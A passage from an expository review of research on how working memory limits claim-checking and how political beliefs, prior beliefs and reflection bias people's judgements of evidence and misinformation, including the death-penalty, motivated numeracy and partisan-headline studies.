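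The reader has to check how the details are linked, because "18%", "rotating shifts" and "two years" all appear in the source. The error shows up only when the reader asks "18% fewer than whom?" Checking the whole claim takes four such questions: who had fewer sick days, fewer than whom, over what period, and according to what evidence. Four short comparisons take longer than a single reading, but each is well within the limits of working memory.

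*Planning Following Stroke* explains relational complexity and segmentation, which means splitting a task into steps that a person can do one after another. A problem's difficulty depends on how much of it a person has to process in parallel, and *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* warns against simply counting all its variables. The seven details in the example are therefore easier to handle than a seven-way interaction would be, and they overload only a reader who tries to compare them all at once.

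Some claims are harder to split into parts. To check the claim that fixed shifts help younger nurses more than older ones, but only in large hospitals, a reader has to relate shift type, age and hospital size all at once. One more condition would make this a four-way interaction, which even the academics in Halford's study struggled with.

Checking each detail of a claim won't reveal what the claim leaves out. If it omitted the word "reported", for example, nothing in it would prompt the reader to ask about the evidence. To catch omissions, the reader also has to check whether each condition in the source appears in the claim.

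### Remembering digits while judging headlines

If checking depends on working memory, filling it with something else should cause more errors. Puebla and colleagues tested this with 634 people, nearly all students, at five Chilean universities. Each participant judged 32 COVID-19 headlines, half true and half false. For 16 headlines, they saw a five-digit number first and had to recall it after their judgement. For the other 16, they recalled the number before they saw the headline, so their memory was free while they judged it.

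| | With the number in mind | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Digits recalled out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.91 |
| Time per headline | 8.68 seconds | 7.98 seconds |
| False headlines accepted | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| d′ | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.07 |

People were slower and forgot more digits under the load, but it had no detectable effect on their judgements. The difference in false alarms was 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.2 to +1.8, calculated from the reported test statistic). The load is therefore unlikely to increase false alarms by more than about two points for similar headlines and participants.

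Differences between people mattered more. People who believed in pseudoscience more strongly tended to accept more false headlines (a correlation of 0.40). Those who scored higher on a test of resisting answers that seem obvious but are wrong tended to accept slightly fewer (−0.17).

A ceiling effect may have hidden the influence of the load. Such an effect occurs when a task is so easy that nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, even under worse conditions. Each participant judged eight false headlines under load and on average accepted fewer than one. By late 2023, when the study took place, the students had been hearing about COVID-19 for more than three years, so many could probably recall whether masks work without any reasoning that the digits might disrupt. Puebla and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that load has no effect.

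The load was also fairly light. Five digits are easy to rehearse silently and to group into two chunks, which leaves part of Cowan's limit of three to five chunks free. Participants had unlimited time, so they could make up for the load by taking an extra 0.7 seconds. They may also have protected their judgements by neglecting a digit. Judgements did get worse in earlier studies that restricted people's time.

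Most importantly, these participants had no source to consult, so the null result doesn't settle whether load matters when a reader has to hold new details and match them with others, as in the nurse example. A better experiment would have people check claims against an unfamiliar article, with and without a memory load, while the claim either stays on the screen or disappears. If working memory limits this kind of checking, the load should impair it most when the claim disappears.

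### Memory span and contradictory texts

Researchers can also test the role of working memory by checking whether people with a larger span notice more contradictions. Studies cited in *Working memory differences in long-distance dependency resolution* found that readers with lower capacity are less successful at connecting pieces of information that are far apart in a text. *Children’s comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* considers two explanations for why children miss inconsistencies, one of which is that the earlier information isn't available in working memory.

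*Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, an eye-tracking study, notes that inconsistencies are harder to spot when the conflicting pieces are separated. This only indirectly supports putting a claim beside its source, because the research concerns children reading a single text.

*The Contribution of Executive Functions When Reading Multiple Texts* describes an experiment by Beker and colleagues that came closer to comparing documents. In it, 105 primary school children read 20 pairs of texts. The second text in each pair contained an inconsistency, which the first text sometimes explained. Children with a larger working memory recalled much more in total (a correlation of 0.75), but they were no better at using the first text to resolve the inconsistency or at combining the two texts in their answers.

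That is evidence against a simple link between working memory span and comparing texts, but it isn't decisive. The children were using an explanation to resolve an inconsistency, which is different from catching a false claim. Differences between people can also reveal little about a limit they all share. A child who can hold three details at once and one who can hold four will both fail at a comparison that needs seven, and both will manage one that needs two.

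Forgetting wasn't the main reason the adults in Frick and Schüler's experiments missed contradictions. A prompt to compare the two sentences might have helped them more than a larger memory.

The evidence that working memory limits people's ability to check claims is mostly indirect. The limit is well established for lists, arrays and interactions. It plausibly causes many of the errors people make with a source in front of them, but this has not been proven. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants with the full article missed 26% of the false answers, but they could equally have read carelessly or looked in the wrong place.

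### How experts' chunks change the task

Expertise changes what counts as one detail. An experienced baker treats "cream butter, sugar and egg" as a single step, and a trained telegraph operator hears whole words instead of the dots and dashes a beginner hears. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan mention a man who could repeat about 80 digits after a year of practice because he had learned to group them into familiar chunks. A researcher who reads clinical trials every day may likewise take in "self-reported, two-year follow-up" as one familiar design, which leaves room in working memory for the figures and the groups.

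This advantage depends on the material. Halford's academics knew how to read interactions, but they had no chunks for the fictitious variables and failed at interactions among five of them. Smith's volunteers, who had only a few minutes to learn their recoding scheme, gained less from it than Smith did after long practice. A checklist handed out just before a check is therefore unlikely to give laypeople an expert's chunks, although it can still help them split the task into steps.

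Chunks can also hide the relationship a checker needs to examine. A driver can read the speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time, but the dial doesn't show how a longer journey time would change the speed. Similarly, an expert who remembers a result as "an 18% reduction" has to bring the comparison group back to mind to find the error in the nurse example. Large chunks also don't always stay whole in memory. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes a model in which some chunks break down into their parts, which would explain why people remember larger chunks less well than they would if memory held a fixed number of chunks of any size.

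An expert might assume the usual comparison group out of habit and overlook an unusual one. But some studies have found that experts fall for the Moses illusion less often than other people, so on familiar subjects their knowledge probably prevents more errors than it causes.

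## How political and personal beliefs affect the weighing of evidence

After comparing a claim with its source, a reader still has to decide how much the source proves. Beliefs can affect this decision even when the reader has understood every figure. A gamekeeper who wants a cull of pine martens might see the capercaillie experiment's use of artificial nests as a serious flaw, while an opponent of the cull might see it as a technicality. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means accepting evidence for one's own view at face value and looking for faults in evidence against it.

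### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, had students weigh two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Every student read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that found the opposite. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side's study had the better method overall. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure in detail.

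The students first read only a study's result and reported how far it had changed their views. They then read about the method and critics' objections to it, rated the study from −8 to 8 and explained their ratings in writing. Finally, they reported again how far their views had changed. These are the average ratings:

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
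| How well done: study finding the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding the opposite | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them, although they were judging the same methods. The opponents weren't impressed by either study, but they judged the one that contradicted their view much more harshly.

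The students also said that the evidence had made their views more extreme. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it. This result, called attitude polarization, made the experiment famous because it suggests that showing both sides the same evidence drives them further apart.

The students' first reactions were more reasonable. After reading only that a study had found deterrence, both groups reported moving towards the death penalty, supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4. The opposite result moved both groups the other way, supporters by 0.7 points and opponents by 0.9. But after reading about the methods and objections, each group reported that even the opposing study had strengthened its own view. The extra detail seems to have given students reasons to dismiss the result they disliked.

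### Why the polarization result is doubtful

People may be poor judges of how much their own views have changed. Someone who has just written a defence of their position may feel more convinced even if their view is the same as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization when people reported how their views on the death penalty had changed. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after reading the evidence has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that genuine polarization occurs only infrequently after people read mixed evidence.

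The experiment also lacked a control group. All 48 students read both studies, so nobody knows how their views would have changed if they had read only one study or none. Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and got very similar ratings. Both groups rated the study that supported their view as higher quality, supporters by 3.2 points and opponents by 2.8. Supporters and opponents again said their views had moved further apart.

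These 118 people were one group in a larger experiment that randomly assigned participants to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Guess and Coppock compared the groups and found that both supporters and opponents had moved in the direction of the evidence they received. So although biased ratings of evidence are well established, people can call a study weak and still be influenced by it.

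The ratings also don't show which side was wrong, because the evidence was weak. In Guess and Coppock's version, one study compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, and the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate in eight of them. Neighbouring states differ in many other ways, so a supporter of the death penalty had good reason to reject the study, but would be biased if they raised such objections only when they disliked the result.

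### Harsher scrutiny of uncongenial arguments

In two experiments reported in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), participants read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They rated arguments for their own position as stronger. They also raised objections to opposing arguments while accepting supporting ones uncritically, a pattern called disconfirmation bias. When participants could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose sources on their own side.

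In Taber and Lodge's experiments, participants' attitudes became stronger, especially among people with strong initial views and a good knowledge of politics. Unlike Lord and his co-authors, Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after. But they had no comparison group that read nothing, so the evidence may not have caused the change. Kuhn and Lao argue that just thinking about a topic can produce this kind of shift.

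A list of objections is also hard to interpret. People who follow the gun debate have heard many replies to the other side's arguments and recall them easily, but they may be less familiar with replies to their own side's. Edwards and Smith (1996) likewise found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and judge them weaker. Edwards and Smith point out that such judgements would logically lead to polarization, since people who find only one side convincing have reason to move towards it.

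Researchers cannot check ratings of an argument's strength against a correct answer. To find out whether beliefs cause mistakes, they need evidence with a correct interpretation.

### A table with a right answer

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. For some participants, the table was about whether a skin cream cured rashes. For others, it was about cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Here is one version of the gun table, with the last two columns added:

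| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Total | Share where crime went up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The tempting answer is that the ban increased crime. Crime went up in 223 cities with a ban and only 107 without one, and among the cities with a ban, far more saw a rise than a fall. But there were more than twice as many cities with a ban, and crime was going up in most cities anyway. The right comparison is between proportions:

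223 / (223 + 75) = 74.8%

107 / (107 + 21) = 83.6%

Cities with a ban were less likely to see crime go up, so the table supports the ban. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer for them was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime go up.

The table is only modest evidence about gun laws. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 even if bans made no difference, and the cities that passed bans may have differed from the others in many ways. But the question was only which result the table supported.

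Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which the usual shortcuts give the wrong answer, and 59% of participants answered incorrectly. Numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, helped people interpret the skin-cream table. Among people in the top tenth on a nine-question numeracy test, 75% interpreted that table correctly, compared with only 57% in the gun versions.

Politics made no meaningful difference to the skin-cream answers but a large one to the gun answers. Liberal Democrats did better when the table favoured the ban, and conservative Republicans did better when it didn't. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much numeracy helped each group, comparing people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three:

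| | Gain from higher numeracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Liberals, table favours the ban | 32 (±20) |
| Conservatives, table favours no ban | 21 (±16) |
| Liberals, table favours no ban | 11 (±20) |
| Conservatives, table favours the ban | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy helped mainly when people liked the correct answer. The gap in accuracy between people who liked the correct answer and people who didn't was 45 points among the more numerate and 25 among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. They propose that people first try a shortcut and stop if they like the answer. If they don't like it, those who are good with numbers work out the proportions and find that the shortcut was wrong. In the table above, a numerate liberal would work out the proportions, while a numerate conservative would stop at the shortcut.

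The experiment supports two separate findings. People interpret data more accurately when it fits their views, and, much more surprisingly, this bias is stronger in people who are good with numbers. The evidence for the second finding was weaker from the start. The accuracy gap between data that fit people's views and data that didn't was 20 points larger among those good with numbers, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4.

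### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

Early replications produced conflicting results. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that Brown University students did better when the data supported their views, but saw no sign that more numerate students were more biased. Their main analysis covered only 55 students, nearly all of them liberal, and they acknowledge that this may have been too few to detect the effect. A guest post published by Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether the study was a convincing replication.

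In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) asked 746 people, mostly British, to interpret a table of data about strict border policies and the radicalization of immigrants. Participants with egalitarian views were less likely to answer correctly when the data supported the stricter policy. This bias wasn't measurably stronger in more numerate participants. But the researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people, and all participants first spent about ten minutes researching the topic online, which could have changed how they reasoned.

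In 2021, Persson, Andersson and colleagues published *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, a large study whose design and analysis they had fixed in advance so that they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. It didn't clearly reproduce the extra bias, and later researchers disagree about whether to call its results mixed or a failure to replicate.

Kahan and a co-author had argued that some replications failed because their samples were small or didn't represent ordinary Americans. To answer this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a high-quality national panel, after confirming with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. Each participant saw the original numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration,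 police accountability or taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Higher numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half did about 19 points better when the data suited their politics and the more numerate half only 2 points better. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference between the halves could be chance. Only the tax table produced a pattern like the original one, and that wasn't statistically significant either.

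McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, found a similar result with data on gun control. Across three studies with 2,799 participants, they also looked at the reasons people gave. People drew more correct conclusions when the data suited their views, but their reasoning was no more valid, and they often reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason.

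The gun table makes it easy for people to pick the column that gives the answer they want. A supporter of the ban could point out that crime went down in 75 cities with a ban and only 21 without one. The conclusion is right, but the reasoning is as faulty as comparing 223 with 107. Picking a column this way doesn't require skill with numbers, which would explain why the bias doesn't grow with numeracy.

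The findings of these experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Participants | Better on congenial data? | More bias among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 in the main analysis | Yes | Not found |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Yes | Not found |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Yes | Not found |
| McKenna and Dunning | 2,799 in three studies | Yes | Not found |

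Some replications have succeeded. Connor and colleagues list four, including one by Kahan and a co-author with 1,596 participants and an Australian one about climate change. Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success, six failures and three mixed results, but their list leaves out two of Connor and colleagues' four successes.

The first finding has held up well. People interpret data more accurately when the data support their views, though the effect in the best sample was 9 points, much smaller than the original experiment suggested. The second finding probably isn't true in general, because the largest and most representative test showed no evidence of it overall, but it may still hold for particular topics or groups.

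Greater numeracy doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In Stagnaro's experiment, more numerate people made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the gap between congenial and uncongenial data stayed the same. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), more numerate people judged two invented studies more evenly, but it was unclear from the data whether numeracy also weakened the tendency to favour the study that matched a person's attitude.

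People on both sides of politics seem to show this bias. In an American study, Guay and Johnston found little evidence that liberals and conservatives differ in it, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the study.

### Measuring bias in individuals

The table experiments compare groups, and because each person sees only one version, researchers can't tell how biased any individual is. Stolp, Finn and colleagues developed a test that gives each person a bias score (*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, 2026). They tried it on 446 Germans, then used it to study another 1,359.

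Participants judge 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about crime and migration. The correct answer suits the political left for ten of the claims and the right for the other ten. Each set of ten contains both true and false claims. For example, the claim that the Arctic's summer ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does today is true, and accepting it suits the left. The claim that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year is false, and rejecting it suits the right.

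The bias score, b′, compares a person's accuracy on the two sets:

b′ = z(share correct where the answer suits the right) − z(share correct where it suits the left)

The function z is the same as for d′ and c. Someone who gets 80% of the right-friendly claims and 60% of the left-friendly ones correct has a b′ of 0.84 − 0.25, or about +0.6. A positive score means a lean to the right and a negative one to the left. Despite its name, b′ doesn't measure response bias as c does, so someone who answers "true" to everything, and therefore makes mistakes in both sets, needn't score as politically biased.

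The scores were moderately reliable, at an estimated 0.65 out of 1 in the first study. That is good enough for comparing groups but not for labelling individuals. The estimate for d′ was only 0.23, partly because the claims were so hard that many people were close to guessing.

Knowledge had little to do with bias. In the larger study, people who knew more about politics leaned slightly to the left on climate (a correlation of −0.16) and hardly at all on crime and migration (−0.06). More educated people also leaned slightly to the left on both subjects. Regardless of direction, the bias was slightly larger among people with more political knowledge (0.15), while education made no difference to its size (0.01).

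Bias on climate and bias on migration had a correlation of 0.35. People who leaned left on climate were somewhat more likely to lean left on migration, but many didn't follow the pattern.

Party loyalty is easier to separate from political values in Germany than in the United States because Germany has several large parties. Among the 1,005 people in this analysis, party identification explained about 28% of the differences in b′ after allowing for age and sex. Five political values together explained about 44%. Combining party and values explained only 2 percentage points more than values alone, but 18 more than party alone. People who cared about sustainability leaned left, and those who valued tradition or opposed immigration leaned right.

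These links partly result from how the researchers built the test. They kept claims for which a person's political orientation predicted the answer in the expected direction, so b′ was bound to correlate with politics. The values questionnaire also overlaps with the claims. It asked people whether they worried about climate change and the arrival of more foreigners, which is close to asking what they believe about those subjects. The finding that values matter more than party may therefore not hold for topics the questionnaire didn't cover.

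Another problem is that a b′ score of zero doesn't guarantee that someone is unbiased, which makes the correlations with the size of the bias hard to interpret. On crime and migration, participants got about 76% of the right-friendly claims correct but 52% of the left-friendly ones. The average b′ on this subject was clearly positive in both studies, but that could mean the right-friendly claims were easier. The researchers do show that difficulty doesn't explain why left-wing and right-wing participants did well on different claims.

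The participants also judged each claim from memory, with no evidence to weigh. The test measures which political side people's mistakes favour, and some of those mistakes could come from what people had read before the test. People on the left, for example, may have read more about Arctic ice. The same problem affects the headline studies, in which people were more likely to doubt news that didn't suit their politics. The table experiments are better evidence about how people weigh evidence, because participants had all the information they needed in front of them.

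### Attempts to reduce the bias

People using the "consider the opposite" technique ask themselves whether they would judge a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this in two experiments, one on biased assimilation and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The technique reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did. Telling people to be fair may do little because most think they already are, whereas considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. With the gun table, a reader can mentally swap the column headings and ask whether they would still accept the same calculation.

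Ballarini and Sloman asked some students to choose the best explanation of the data before answering, from a list of rival explanations that included the usual shortcuts and the comparison of proportions. This nearly removed the bias among more numerate students. Without the list, they did 25 percentage points better on congenial problems than on uncongenial ones, and with it only 3 points better. Their overall accuracy rose from 43% to 68%.

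The gap also shrank among less numerate students, from 26 points to 11, but mainly because their accuracy fell from 28% to 13%. The groups were tiny, so these figures are rough, but they show why a smaller bias isn't always an improvement. Any test of a remedy has to measure accuracy as well as bias.

Making the numbers easier to read may work better for people who struggle with proportions. In *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference presentation by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), participants' first conclusions about a politically charged problem matched their ideology, but the bias dropped significantly when they saw a simplified version. A journalist reporting the gun data could similarly print 74.8% and 83.6% instead of the four counts.

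More general preparation has been less successful. McKenna and Dunning found that statistical training didn't reduce the advantage of data that fit people's beliefs. In the experiment by Connor and colleagues, ten minutes of online research beforehand didn't prevent the bias, whether people used an ordinary search engine or a website that pairs articles with rebuttals. Some participants had technical trouble with the website, and every group did some research, so the experiment can't show whether either method reduced the bias slightly.

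Another method, self-affirmation, is meant to make unwelcome evidence less threatening. People first reflect on something they value about themselves, such as a skill or a friendship. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) found in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* that people who had done this evaluated evidence against their views with less bias. Connor and colleagues doubt that self-affirmation reliably reduces this bias, because researchers first developed such exercises to counter the effects of negative stereotypes on test performance, and findings in that field have replicated poorly.

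## Whether biased judgement comes from motives, prior beliefs or too little thought

Suppose a supporter of gun control misreads a table showing that a handgun ban failed. She may want the ban to work and stop as soon as she finds a reading she likes. She may have seen good evidence that bans work, so that the opposite result looks like a mistake. Or she may have taken the first answer that came to mind. These explanations make different predictions:

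| | Motives | Prior beliefs | Too little thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | She wants one answer to be true | One answer already seems likelier to her | She accepts her first impression |
| If both sides start with the same beliefs | They still lean apart | They agree | They make mistakes, but not on any particular side |
| If people think for longer | The bias stays or grows | The bias stays | Mistakes become rarer on both sides |
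| If the answer threatens their identity less | The bias shrinks | No change | No change |

All three could be true at once, and the difficulty is to measure how much each contributes.

### Why people can't believe whatever they like

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular one. Both goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of reasoning a person uses. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well may recall more of her successes than her failures, and may invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work.

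Kunda proposes that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have recalled different things if they had wanted a different conclusion. On this account, bias should be largest when the evidence is ambiguous. The gamekeeper who wants a cull of pine martens can object to the artificial nests, but he would find it harder to explain away the camera records of hens with chicks.

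Accuracy goals often reduce bias. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others considered more alternatives and were less swayed by first impressions. Telling people they would have to justify their judgements had no effect if they had already seen the information. But accuracy goals can make judgements worse when people don't know a better way to reason. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person gave more weight to useless details.

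Kunda also describes an objection critics raised in the 1970s, that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because these seem more plausible given what they already believe.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayes' rule gives the mathematics behind this objection. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, whether the claim it reports on is true or false. If a reader gives the claim a probability p before the source reports that it is true, the probability afterwards should be

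0.8p / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

If a source is four times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, its report makes the odds that the claim is true four times as high. A reader who started at 50% moves to 80%, but one who started at 10% moves only to about 31%. Both treat the source identically. The second reader still thinks the claim is probably false because of a lower starting belief, which explains the difference without any wish to reject the claim.

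Readers are also often unsure how good a source is. Suppose a reader thinks a source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time, or to be guessing. If the reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, they expect a good source to report it as true 26% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) and a guessing source to do so 50% of the time. When the source reports the claim as true, the reader's probability that the source is good should fall from 50% to 26/(26 + 50), or 34%.

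| Belief in the claim beforehand | Belief afterwards, if the source is known to be right 80% of the time | Trust that the source is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 34% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 60% |

Two reasonable people can thus read the same report and come to disagree about the outlet as well as the claim.

*The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) extends this reasoning to politically biased sources. Someone who has heard a politician defend her party's failed policies should expect her to praise its successful ones too. A listener certain that she would praise the party's policies whether or not they worked learns nothing from her praise, but would learn a lot from criticism.

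People's own explanations fit this account. In *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation* (2026), 38 Australians collected 254 examples of what they considered misinformation during an election. Their most common reason for considering a claim misinformation was that it contradicted what they already knew (28%), followed by perceived bias (22%). A motivated reasoner might sincerely give the same reasons, though, since in Kunda's theory people don't notice their motives influencing their reasoning.

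Prior beliefs may also come from earlier wishes. Someone who has spent ten years dismissing every unwelcome study will have strong beliefs, which make the next dismissal look reasonable. Pennycook and Rand, in *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021), accept this possibility but point out that most studies have to assume it. They add that the apparent effect of politics usually shrinks greatly or disappears once researchers account for people's prior factual beliefs.

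### Separating wishes from prior beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the two most common experimental designs can't settle the question. In one design, researchers describe the same method but switch the result, as in the death-penalty experiment and the gun table. Switching the result changes both how welcome it is and how plausible it seems. In the other design, researchers attribute the same information to different parties, which also changes how trustworthy the source seems.

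Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoids the problem by giving people messages from which they should learn nothing about the source. This is the case in the middle row of the table above, where trust stays at 50%. In one question, participants learned that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They then estimated the rate for 2016, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Next, they received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the accurate source.

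Because each participant considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, neither message should have changed their trust in the source. Republicans and Democrats start with different guesses, but comparing the answer with each person's own guess adjusts for this.

The main analysis covered 897 Americans who preferred one party. They put the chance that a message came from the accurate source 9 percentage points higher when the message favoured their party. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. On political topics, participants trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones, because when someone has guessed too high, a false message says the answer is higher still. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with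 new participants and confirmed the main results.

Another possible explanation is that participants guessed hastily at first and moved towards their party's view on further thought, which would also lead them to find the welcome message more believable. Thaler found that people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The effect is also modest, with differences in how people treated the messages accounting for 13% of the variation in their political beliefs.

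Researchers can also remove differences in prior knowledge and belief between groups by assigning people new identities at random. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* reports two experiments that did this with 1,411 Americans. People still accepted information more readily when it suited their assigned identity. Hubeny, one of the researchers, explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* that they wanted to remove differences in prior beliefs completely and see whether the bias survived.

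Together with Thaler's results, this is good evidence that motives can bias judgement independently of prior beliefs. We can't tell from it how much of real partisans' bias comes from motives. A lifelong party member cares more about the party than a participant does about a new group, but has also had decades to form different beliefs.

### The case for too little thought

Pennycook and Rand argue that people fall for false news mainly because they don't think carefully or lack relevant knowledge. Much of their evidence comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents, and finding it takes a moment's checking.

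Pennycook and Rand pooled 14 American studies in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines, and split the participants into a more reflective and a less reflective half. The more reflective half was better at telling true headlines from false ones. The difference between the halves was about twice as large as the difference between how well people judged headlines that suited their politics and how well they judged headlines that didn't.

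People were also slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their party. Pennycook and Rand argue that they should have done worse on these headlines if loyalty blinded them to the truth. More reflective people were also less likely to believe false headlines that suited their party. If they had been using their reasoning to defend their party, they should have been more likely to believe them.

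These are correlations, and reflective people may do better for other reasons, such as looking up more claims in daily life and therefore recognising more of the headlines. But Pennycook and Rand also point to the experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which reconsidering hurried judgements reduced people's belief in false news from either side. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that thought may not help when a person's background knowledge is distorted. Someone who has read only false reports about a vaccine knows little that could correct a first impression.

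### Why equal discernment can hide partisan bias

A person can tell true from false equally well for congenial and uncongenial claims and still be strongly biased. In the earlier example, Ann accepted 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and Bob accepted 60% and 20%. If Carol judges congenial headlines as Ann does and uncongenial ones as Bob does, her d′ is 1.1 for both, so a comparison of sensitivity shows no partisan bias. But her c is −0.29 for congenial headlines and +0.29 for uncongenial ones, because she is much readier to accept claims she likes.

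Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* (2023), therefore define partisan bias as the c for uncongenial headlines minus the c for congenial ones, which is about 0.6 for Carol. In four experiments, they showed 2,423 Americans 60 political headlines without naming the sources. Participants could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well but had a large partisan bias. The two measures were almost unrelated.

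In one experiment, some participants had seven seconds to give their first reaction to each headline, while others had unlimited time and were told to think carefully. More thought made people slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones but had no detectable effect on partisan bias.

Gawronski and colleagues then used both measures to predict which false headlines people would believe. They calculated the measures from half of the headlines and made predictions for the other half, so that the same answers didn't count twice. Partisan bias was the stronger and more consistent predictor. People with more partisan bias believed more false headlines that favored their political side and fewer that went against it.

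These two effects largely cancel out in a test with equal numbers of congenial and uncongenial headlines. With a d′ of 1.1 and no bias, Carol would accept about 29% of false headlines. With her bias, she accepts 40% of the congenial ones and 20% of the uncongenial ones, for an average of 30%. Her bias therefore changes which false headlines she believes but hardly affects how many. If 90% of the false headlines she saw were congenial, however, she would accept 38% of them.

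This explains much of the disagreement with Pennycook and Rand. Reflection matters more than partisan bias for how many mistakes people make on a balanced test, but less for which side those mistakes favour. A later review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), treats sensitivity, the general readiness to answer "true" and the bias towards one's own views as three separate factors.

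Partisan bias in the cut-off, c, doesn't show that people are motivated, because prior beliefs would shift it too. Gawronski, Ng and Luke tried to separate the effects of motives and prior beliefs with 751 participants. Some wrote about why a personal value mattered to them, and others about a time they had failed to live up to one. If unwelcome headlines threaten people's sense of who they are, those who wrote about a failure should have been more defensive and therefore more biased. If people reject the headlines because they are confident in their beliefs, those who wrote about why a value mattered should have been more biased, since affirming a value raises confidence.

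The exercise changed people's feelings about themselves and their confidence, but partisan bias was the same in both groups. Either the two processes matter little, or their effects cancelled out. In an interview for Dolan's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests* (2023), Gawronski said there was very little evidence for wishful thinking and pointed to overconfidence instead. The experiments with randomly assigned identities have since considerably strengthened the case that motives bias judgement.

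### Reflection and politics across 31 experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues estimated both kinds of effect from the individual answers of 11,561 Americans. In the last column of the table, a positive number means people were more inclined to answer "true", which is the opposite of the sign used for c. Average sensitivity in this model was 1.19.

| | Sensitivity | Readiness to answer "true" |
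|---|---|---|
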